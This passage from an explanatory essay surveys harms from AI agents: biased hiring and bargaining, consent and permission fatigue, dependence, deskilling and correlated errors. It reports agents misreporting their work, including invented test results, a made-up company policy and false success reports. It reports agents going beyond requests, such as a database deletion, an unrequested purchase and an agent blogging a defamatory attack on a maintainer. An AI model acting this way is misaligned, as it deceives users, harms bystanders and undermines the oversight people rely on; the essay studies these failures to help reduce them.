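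Part of that gap came from the men's versions using words like "decisive" and the women's using words like "empathetic". When the team gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they were tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they were tested as senior experts. None of Gao and colleagues' newer models favoured men for interviews. A hiring agent might therefore invite more women but suggest lower pay for them, and a company that tested only the invitations would miss the difference in pay.

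Irrelevant details other than names and pronouns can also affect a model's choice between applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models prefer résumés they wrote to equivalent ones written by people, and that this preference is stronger in larger models. An applicant could gain an advantage just by using the same model as the employer.

Rejected applicants have difficulty noticing any of this because they see their own rejection but not the answer an otherwise identical applicant with another name would have received.

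### Fast sellers and slow ones

Agents that shop for their users also distribute income among sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted certain Mexican dishes and an amenity such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent, instructed to meet every requirement at the lowest price, searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

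The agents chose the first offer that arrived 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring building contractors (60% for the first offer and 13.3% for the third). No customer had asked for a quick reply. A cheaper restaurant whose owner answers messages between orders would lose business to one with instant automatic replies.

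The order of the search results mattered much less. When the list had three identical businesses, the leading models chose each about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Customers also did worse when the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three. Their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list brings in more poor early offers, which the agents accept. Since all the customers and businesses were synthetic, the experiment can't show whether real customers or businesses would have noticed their losses.

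### Stronger and weaker bargainers

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee received $100 to spend and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting them. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Employees exchanged goods only for the 186 deals made in one of the all-Opus runs.

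People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect, so a person with the weaker model could not make up the difference with tougher instructions.

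The people who did worse mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Participants also ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

That split is compatible with chance, but it doesn't prove that people were indifferent. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. But these participants could compare their results side by side. Someone who uses a weak agent in an ordinary market sees only one result and is even less likely to notice the loss.

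The shares in this experiment were unequal because some people had stronger agents than others, not because an agent decided between two people. Any gain in price for one side of a sale was a loss for the other, which makes paid tiers harder to defend for bargaining than for most other services. The person on the other side of the deal didn't choose to face a customer with a stronger agent, and may not know that the customer paid for one.

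### Is every priority a fault?

No scheduler could literally follow Bryan and colleagues' advice that "bias and prioritization of any user regardless of context should be avoided". *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes the trade-off in outpatient clinics between patients' waiting time and the idle time and overtime of staff. Scheduling appointments closer together keeps doctors busy but makes patients wait longer. A clinic that gives its last appointment to a patient with chest pain also puts one user before another, and few people would object. Han, Hosseini and colleagues point out in *Fair Like Us?* (2026) that no single definition of fairness can always be satisfied. For instance, if two people want one indivisible thing, the one who goes without will envy the other.

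Critics can therefore argue that ranking people is unavoidable, and that an agent is at fault only if it ranks them on irrelevant or undisclosed grounds. Chest pain is relevant to a medical appointment, but a surname isn't. The preference for poorer countries in AlDahoul and colleagues' study may be relevant, but nobody disclosed it.

There is a good defense of Microsoft's warning. According to the taxonomy, this failure is expected in systems that "do not explicitly set prioritization parameters", so the warning is best read as applying to priorities that nobody set. A clinic's written rule about urgent cases would be exempt. The strict wording also spares designers from judging each hidden preference by the reasons a model gives for it. Han and colleagues studied the written reasoning of three models that were judging whether their share of some treasure was fair. The standard the models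 applied depended mainly on how the question was put, such as whether it asked if the share was acceptable or offered a swap. Such reasons are weak evidence, as was the agent's explanation after the Replit deletion.

The reply successfully defends Microsoft's intention, but "regardless of context" is still wrong as a rule for designers. The critics' test is better, though it misses some problems. The number of people in each office is a relevant ground for choosing a meeting time, and the company can tell everyone that choosing the time this way minimises total inconvenience. But its three employees in Singapore will still be meeting at 1:00 every week. They object to the rule itself, so correcting the model's biases wouldn't help them. The company can answer their complaint by rotating the meeting or paying them for the night work.

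### What designers can do

The most useful step is to state the rule for setting priorities. When meeting-room bookings conflict, the office scheduler's prompt in *MAP* (2025) puts client consultations first, then team meetings, then brainstorming, then everything else. Employees can read and dispute this order. They can also exploit it by calling every chat a client consultation, so someone has to check how bookings are labeled.

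Models don't always follow the rules in their prompts. Yang and colleagues told models whose instructions took precedence, and GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy in following the right instructions fell from 94% when users agreed to 87% when they conflicted. In a separate test, the best of 26 models arranged a valid meeting in only 80% of cases, and some models assumed that people were free without asking them. When a rule is as simple as adding up hours, it is safer to have the model collect everyone's free times and ordinary code pick the slot.

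Designers should also log each choice, including the options, the rule, the data and the burden on each person. Without a log, an employer can't account for its decisions in court, as in Microsoft's example of the annual rewards. The program should write the log, rather than relying on the model's account of its own reasons. A log is also the only way to see a burden build up, because a single 1:00 meeting looks like bad luck until the log shows twenty in a row.

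Swap tests can show whether a name or place has influenced the choice. For the calendar agent, a tester could swap the office sizes, so that Singapore has ten people and Seattle three. Under the smallest-total rule, the meeting should move to 16:00 in Singapore, which is midnight in Seattle. An agent that leaves it at 9:00 in Seattle is favouring Seattle for some other reason. The tester should also list the offices in reverse order, as AlDahoul and colleagues did with countries, and repeat identical requests to see how much the answers vary on their own.

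Such tests have to be large. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in about 6% of pairs, so a test of 100 pairs would typically find six differences, perhaps four in one direction and two in the other. Detecting a bias of that size reliably takes about 1,000 pairs. Swap tests also detect only the influences that testers think to swap, so changing the names on a résumé won't reveal a model's preference for its own prose. Testing is still necessary when a model has been instructed to be fair. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job, leaving gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

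A swap test can't show whether the rule itself is too harsh. An agent that always keeps the smallest office up until 2:00 passes, because it would treat any small office the same way. People therefore also need a way to appeal to someone who can change both the decision and the rule. Yang and colleagues want users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions and its priorities to come from a policy that others can audit.

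But people appeal only if they know they have lost something, and most of the participants with weaker agents in Anthropic's market didn't know. An agent's operator therefore has to show users how they compare with others. In the invented company, the operator could send the Singapore staff a monthly summary showing that each of them had 32 hours of inconvenience from four meetings while their colleagues in Seattle had none.

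## Harm through misplaced trust, unclear consent and dependence

An agent can treat all its users equally and still harm them through what they believe about it. A user may approve an action without knowing what it involves, or accept a false report that a job is finished. Over months, the same user may come to depend on the agent for company or lose the skill to do the work without it. None of these harms requires an attacker, and many leave no obvious damage, such as an empty database.

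### A taxonomy built from 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified failures by what broke down between an agent and the people around it. They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who rebuilt incidents beside matched controls. Wang and Zhu's team started with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. They searched by product name, tag and title to find 950 candidates, then checked each candidate's sources and kept 695.

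Two researchers described the breakdown in 200 of these incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 failure modes. They also rated the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part in each step and high if the agent worked alone between the user's interventions. When the two labelled 139 incidents separately, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes and 0.95 for autonomy.

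| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear origin of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Going beyond the request | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure | 152 | 38 |
| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| | Failed stop or handover to a person | 42 | 17 |
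| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour that drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Authority that outlives its purpose | 44 | 28 |
| | Emotional or cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

One incident can have several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695. All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but they take different forms at each. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If limited to searching, the same model could only have given him a list of prices.

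Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. They therefore warn against treating an approval step, a lower level of autonomy, a good benchmark score or months without trouble as enough protection.

The taxonomy defines an agent more broadly than a language model with tools. Its incidents include a smart speaker that played music at 2 a.m. and an image program that lightened an Asian student's skin. In a few incidents, an attacker tricked the agent, so those aren't safety failures under the working definition. The team also concedes that high-autonomy incidents needed no new modes partly because two-thirds of the incidents used to build the categories were low-autonomy.

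The categories are probably more reliable than the counts. The team checked a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, but at that rate the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all the relevant ones.

### Consent to an action the user can't see

Informed consent requires that a person know what an action is and what it may lead to, and be free to refuse. In the e-mail example by Bryan and colleagues, the request didn't include the recipients or the contents, so the user approved sending an e-mail but did not consent to sharing a sensitive document. This failure is easy to fix because the program already has the addresses and the attachment when it asks for approval.

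Other permission requests are harder to explain because nobody knows in advance what the requested action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to build a piece of software. The command looks routine, but the build can run a third-party script that reads private keys and changes settings. The paper presents a file system called YoloFS, which holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects and accepted them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less input from the user.

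But even a clear description doesn't guarantee a careful decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions served the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request stated the data, recipient or amount in plain words.

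Participants who decided on every action approved, on average, 40% of the seven actions that went too far. That figure depends partly on how Yan defined "too far". One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 88% of these participants approved it. Without that call, the average is 32%.

Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. The 67% is partly a selection effect, since people with a "never" rule got no such requests. But even counting the actions those rules blocked, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random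 assignment had ended. Writing rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control, though the experiment didn't test this. People in every group reported a high sense of control.

Professional users are hardly more careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

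Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than ordinary users. That could explain why they rarely refused, but not why they refused less often in long sessions, since they had no more at stake at the start.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Plans may contain more mistakes than single commands, but they are also easier to judge, because users see them less often and can read what the agent is trying to achieve.

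People describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

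Consent is harder to judge when a user gets a complete, readable request and approves it without reading it. Contract law generally holds people to what they sign, whether or not they read it. That seems fair for one clear question about a large payment, but it is much less fair for the hundredth question of an afternoon. The agent's maker decides how many questions to ask and has good evidence that people stop reading. A maker that wants real consent has to save its questions for actions with serious consequences.

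### False reports and borrowed names

After approving a job, the user usually learns how it went from the agent's own report. How reliable that report is depends on how often the agent reports its failures. Suppose an agent finishes 90% of its jobs and reports success on all of those it finishes. If it also reports success on half of the unfinished jobs, a report of success is correct about 95% of the time (0.90 / 0.95). If it reports success on every job, a report of success is correct 90% of the time, and the user learns nothing from reading it.

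Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results, and only 21% acknowledged the damage. These reports can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary work, but they suggest that agents are seldom the first to tell users that their files have disappeared.

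A false report does more damage when others build on it. The agent of Lovable, a service that generates websites, wrote a login check with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues relate that more than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. No step in building or publishing the applications had signalled an error.

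Warning users about this may not be enough. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% already doubted that agents do what they claim to be doing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which a model's erroneous advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The review also describes physicians making the opposite mistake of trusting AI too little. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. Users who trusted AI less would avoid some errors but make others, so they need a way to tell which answers to trust.

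People can also misjudge whom they are dealing with. Cursor customers who asked about a login fault got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, which said that company policy allowed only one device. No such policy existed. Customers took the message for an official statement and complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. In a more serious case, a chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to travel there.

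Impersonation is harder to judge when the person whose name the agent uses has agreed to it. In Bryan and colleagues' example, a newcomer confides in a supposed colleague. Every employee has an agent that arranges meetings in that employee's name, but passing on news isn't part of the agent's job.

Secretaries have long written letters for their employers to sign, so writing in someone else's name isn't wrong in itself. The newcomer was harmed because the colleague never got the message. A label saying "AI assistant" would help, but the newcomer might still assume that the assistant passes messages on, so the agent should also state what it can't do, or forward whatever falls outside its job. A label would have helped Cursor's customers less, because a policy invented by a labelled agent is still false.

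### Attachment and returned prejudice

An agent that remembers past conversations can ask about last week's quarrel or a parent's operation, and a user may start to feel that it knows them. Users can become emotionally reliant even on systems that don't act for them, as 49 of the 54 dependency incidents in the taxonomy by Wang, Zhu and colleagues involved low autonomy. In one, a 14-year-old boy became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion chatbot over ten months and grew isolated from family and friends. He died by suicide in February 2024, and a lawsuit alleged that the chatbot had fuelled his attachment.

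These cases show that attachment, isolation and terrible outcomes have occurred together, but not that one caused another. Isolated people may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, and an incident database doesn't include people who used the same product without harm. A developer's count of attached users would show how common attachment is, but not whether the product caused it. To find out whether memory deepens attachment, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the same agent with or without memory, then compare their loneliness and their contact with other people some months later.

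Memory can also lead an agent to repeat a user's prejudices back to them, as with the misogynistic remarks in the example by Bryan and colleagues. The program saves a summary of the user's opinions and adds it to the model's input in later sessions. The model tends to produce text consistent with its input, so its answers fit those opinions. The user may take this agreement as independent confirmation, although it comes from their own remarks. Bryan and colleagues add that in a system of several agents, one biased agent can pass its bias to the others.

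The evidence is better for the first half of this loop than for the second. Users can certainly shift an agent's behaviour. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent running it to set prices to zero and give goods away, until the business went broke. Users of the chatbot Tay turned it racist within sixteen hours. Neither incident shows that the agent's answers strengthened its users' views, the step that would make the loop harmful to them.

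A user's attachment to an agent and the agent's repetition of his prejudice can require opposite remedies. Suppose a lonely man's agent remembers and brings up both his dislike of immigrants and the story of his divorce. Erasing its memory would stop it from repeating his prejudice, but could also cause the grief that Bryan and colleagues describe in a user whose agent loses its personality. If the company stored the two memories as separate entries that he could see and edit, it could remove one and keep the other. He might not want the prejudiced entry removed, but the company could keep it and still stop the agent from presenting his opinions as its own conclusions.

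### Skills that people and organisations lose

People who let an agent do their work get less practice at it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how this affects learners. The 52 participants, mostly junior programmers, were randomly assigned to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a programming library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which published the trial. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant.

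The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is worrying because people need this skill to check an agent's work. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those keener to learn may have asked more questions.

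Other trials found conflicting overall effects. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. In both studies, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished text or solutions. How people use an assistant may therefore matter more than whether they have one, though here too participants chose for themselves how to use it.

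In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used AI. Some of this gap may come from spending less time on the work, since the students without AI worked nearly twice as long on one task.

People may not notice that they are learning less. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles performed better while using AI than later without it. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked it for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the help didn't necessarily cause the difference. Still, anyone who judged their skill by their assisted results would have overestimated it.

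The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen. These systems are not agents, but they also take over some of what a skilled person would otherwise watch for. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at Polish clinics found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

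The study compared 19 doctors before and after the change but had no comparison group that never used AI, so something else that happened over the same period could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference compatible with chance (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so the Norwegian result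 is evidence against a loss that large.

The two trials measured different things, however. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors lose the habit of searching for the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would mostly fail to detect that change. The two studies included only 13 and 19 doctors, too few to establish how common the loss is.

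An organisation can lose a skill when the people who have it leave, even if no employee gets worse at it. Suppose five accountants at a firm know how to produce the accounts by hand, each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and their replacements learn only to run the agent. The chance that all five have left is 14% after five years (0.67⁵) and 57% after ten (0.89⁵). Nobody will notice the loss until the agent's provider closes or doubles its price. Bryan and colleagues add that working relationships can disappear in the same way when agents attend meetings in people's place. Their account is a forecast, and measuring such a loss would take years of records from firms that use agents and firms that don't.

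Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few bookkeepers can still add long columns in their heads, and their clients are no worse off. The loss matters when somebody still needs the skill to check the system's work, take over when it fails, or decide whether to replace it. So the firm can let its staff forget how to type invoices, but it needs a few people who can tell when the accounts are wrong. It could keep them in practice by having them produce one month's accounts a year without the agent.

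### May an informed adult choose to rely on an agent?

Many users would reply that relying on an agent is their own business. Adults hand their taxes to accountants and let satellite navigation replace their sense of direction, and few people think adults need protection from this. Someone who knowingly lets a skill fade in exchange for free evenings has made a choice, even if a researcher can measure the loss. A lonely person may also reasonably prefer an agent's company to none.

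Relying on an automatic checker can even be safer than reviewing commands oneself. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. These figures give users a good reason to stop reviewing every command.

The reply is sound for much everyday use, but it assumes that the adult is informed, and the studies of consent and skill give reasons to doubt this. Yan's participants felt in control even while they approved actions that nobody had asked for. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do. The people who solved puzzles with AI got results that hid their own skill level. Telling users once that skills may fade isn't enough, because they need to know how far their own have faded, which they can learn only by working without the agent now and then.

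The reply also doesn't cover a boy of 14 or a man whose cognitive impairment keeps him from recognising that he is talking to a chatbot. Even for a competent adult, it weakens over time. A programmer who decides to let an agent write all the code can reconsider a month later, but after three years may no longer be able to judge whether the code is good, and therefore whether the decision was a good one.

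The harm from relying on an agent often falls on someone other than the person who chose to rely on it. An employer may introduce an agent while the employees lose the skill that made them employable, and a patient has no say in how much practice the doctor has had without AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues include the case of a Tesla driver who had used the car's Autopilot for months and praised it in videos. On his last journey, the system was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. The car drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. He had chosen to rely on the system and probably knew it better than most customers, but the lorry's driver had no part in that choice.

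## Harm to bystanders and to society as a whole

The lorry driver had never used Autopilot, but he knew at once that something had gone wrong and whose car it was. Other people may be harmed by an agent they never used without finding out.

Microsoft says safety failures harm "users or society at large", which leaves out individual bystanders. Users, bystanders and society differ in what they can do about the harm. A user can stop using the product and may be able to read its log. A bystander, such as a man whom an agent wrongly named in a complaint to the council, often knows about the harm but has no contract with anyone involved and no access to the log. Harm to society can be spread over many people, with each loss too small to complain or sue over. If companies' telephone agents keep two million callers waiting ten minutes longer than necessary each, the callers lose about 333,000 hours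 in total.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, and the agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as a 1,100-word rant that contained invented facts and tried to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

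The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

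A file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an "asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Its instructions also let the agent edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

None of this is certain, because the only activity records available are the agent's public actions on GitHub. According to Shambaugh's post on the forensics, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was running the account, but the records would not include a short private message from the operator. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved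 the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. The AI Incident Database entry also describes the post only as "allegedly" published by the agent.

This was a safety failure if the agent acted without direction, and misuse if the operator ordered the attack. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters less than people suppose, because either way such attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace. It does matter less to the next target, but the two cases need different remedies. Requiring the operator to approve each post would probably have prevented the attack if the operator only wanted bugs fixed, but it would not stop an operator who wanted the attack.

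### The argument from scale

Shambaugh could at least see what had happened to him. A broader argument concerns mistakes that are too ordinary to attract attention:

1. Many people and companies rely on the same few models.
2. The errors of those models coincide.
3. Harm that is spread thinly goes unnoticed.
4. Society can therefore suffer a large loss even though each deployment looks acceptable.

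Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) made an early version of this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They proved that a group can make worse decisions overall after everyone switches to one shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each member used before. In hiring, for instance, a good applicant whom one firm overlooks may find a job at another firm that judges differently, but if both firms use the same ranking, both overlook her.

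Reliance on a few suppliers is fairly well documented. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a finding that over 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same résumé-screening service, though customers of one service can still set different criteria. For agents, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Claude Code alone would write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026.

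### How far errors coincide

Agents that fail at the same time can do more harm than agents that fail independently, even if the average number of failures is the same. Suppose 1,000 clinics use booking agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten clinics are affected each day, and neighbouring clinics can take their patients. If all the agents fail together, the average is still ten a day, but the failures all happen on one day in 100, when all 1,000 clinics are affected and there is nowhere to send the patients.

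Copies of one model make similar mistakes. When the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, so ten of them carried only about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / 7.1).

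Switching to another company's model gives limited protection against errors, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

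In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, asking all three is equivalent to getting about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro contrasts this with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from another study. Some of the correlation would arise between any forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

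*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a similar objection to much of this research. Two models that both fail hard questions and pass easy ones will seem similar even if they have nothing else in common. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But their method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample fails the same questions because of a shared blind spot, the method counts those questions as hard and finds no excess agreement. For example, OpenAI's models looked uncorrelated when tested alone, and their similarity appeared only after other companies' models were added to the sample.

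This objection affects the choice of remedy, because changing models won't help if the questions are simply hard. It matters less to the people harmed, such as a patient with an unusual illness whom every agent misjudges, because the difficulty of the case doesn't reduce the harm.

Similar agents can also waste a shared resource by all making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that all saw the same record. With a Gemini model, giving each agent a different number raised completions from 5.0 to 7.3 per group, while giving all nine the same number had little effect. Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice in every condition, so this remedy does not work for every model.

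### Who is shut out everywhere

*Algorithmic Pluralism* calls such shared systems a bottleneck, because the same people may be rejected wherever they apply. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none, so the ratio is about 60. However, some of this agreement may be justified, because firms that judge well should often agree and some of the résumés were a poor fit for the job.

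Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews matter mainly because they lead to jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who those ten are. Kim and colleagues' simulation also found some benefits for applicants when all firms used one model. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better on average. Applying to 30 firms instead of one only about doubled a person's chance of being hired, whereas it made them seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random. People with less time to apply were therefore at less of a disadvantage when firms shared a model.

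This is a good reply for jobs, but it relies on the number of jobs being fixed. Deleted databases and wrong doses of medicine have no fixed total, so one person's loss doesn't spare anyone else.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared system may stop trying things too early. Suppose a town's best restaurant has a bad first week. An agent looking for the best dinner for its own user will avoid it, because no user wants a worse meal for the benefit of later customers. If all agents share the same information, nobody goes back and nobody learns that the restaurant is good. Separate groups of agents with separate information would have different early experiences, and one group might keep going. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the shared system is more likely to miss the best option. The loss is hard to notice because nobody knows which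 dinner they missed. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately showing some less proven options.

### Whether anyone notices

Suppose an agent harms an outsider in one run out of 10,000, and a typical company runs it 2,000 times a year. Each company has an 82% chance of a year without any such harm (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). If 50,000 companies use the agent, it harms about 10,000 outsiders a year, even though most of the companies have no harmful runs that year.

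The model's supplier is better placed to notice, because it serves all 50,000 companies. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination can be easier to detect and remove in a single algorithm than in a mixture of many. A supplier can also repair a fault for everyone at once. But although the supplier sees what the agent did, it may not see what happened to the outsider afterwards, and it may have little reason to look.

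If 1,000 clinics fail on the same day, the news will report it. The harm stays hidden when agents make the same kind of error at different times. If every booking agent allows five minutes too few for patients who need an interpreter, no single appointment looks like a failure, but the same patients lose time at every clinic they visit.

Human institutions make correlated mistakes too. Banks that rely on the same risk models can fail together, and doctors trained from the same textbooks can share an error for decades. Spiro's data suggest that the models learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasting errors across five subjects already followed a pattern similar to the models' (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five data points). Spiro did not detect any influence of the models on expert forecasters afterwards, but the study had only about a 23%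 chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

A fair comparison is therefore between agents and real clerks, banks and doctors, rather than hypothetical people whose mistakes are all independent. On current evidence, agents probably make the same mistakes as each other more often than individual people do, but nobody has shown that they do so more often than institutions with shared rules. The argument from scale establishes that a large, unnoticed loss is possible. Finding out whether one is occurring would require measurements across many deployments, which hardly anyone has made.

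### When every user has their own agent

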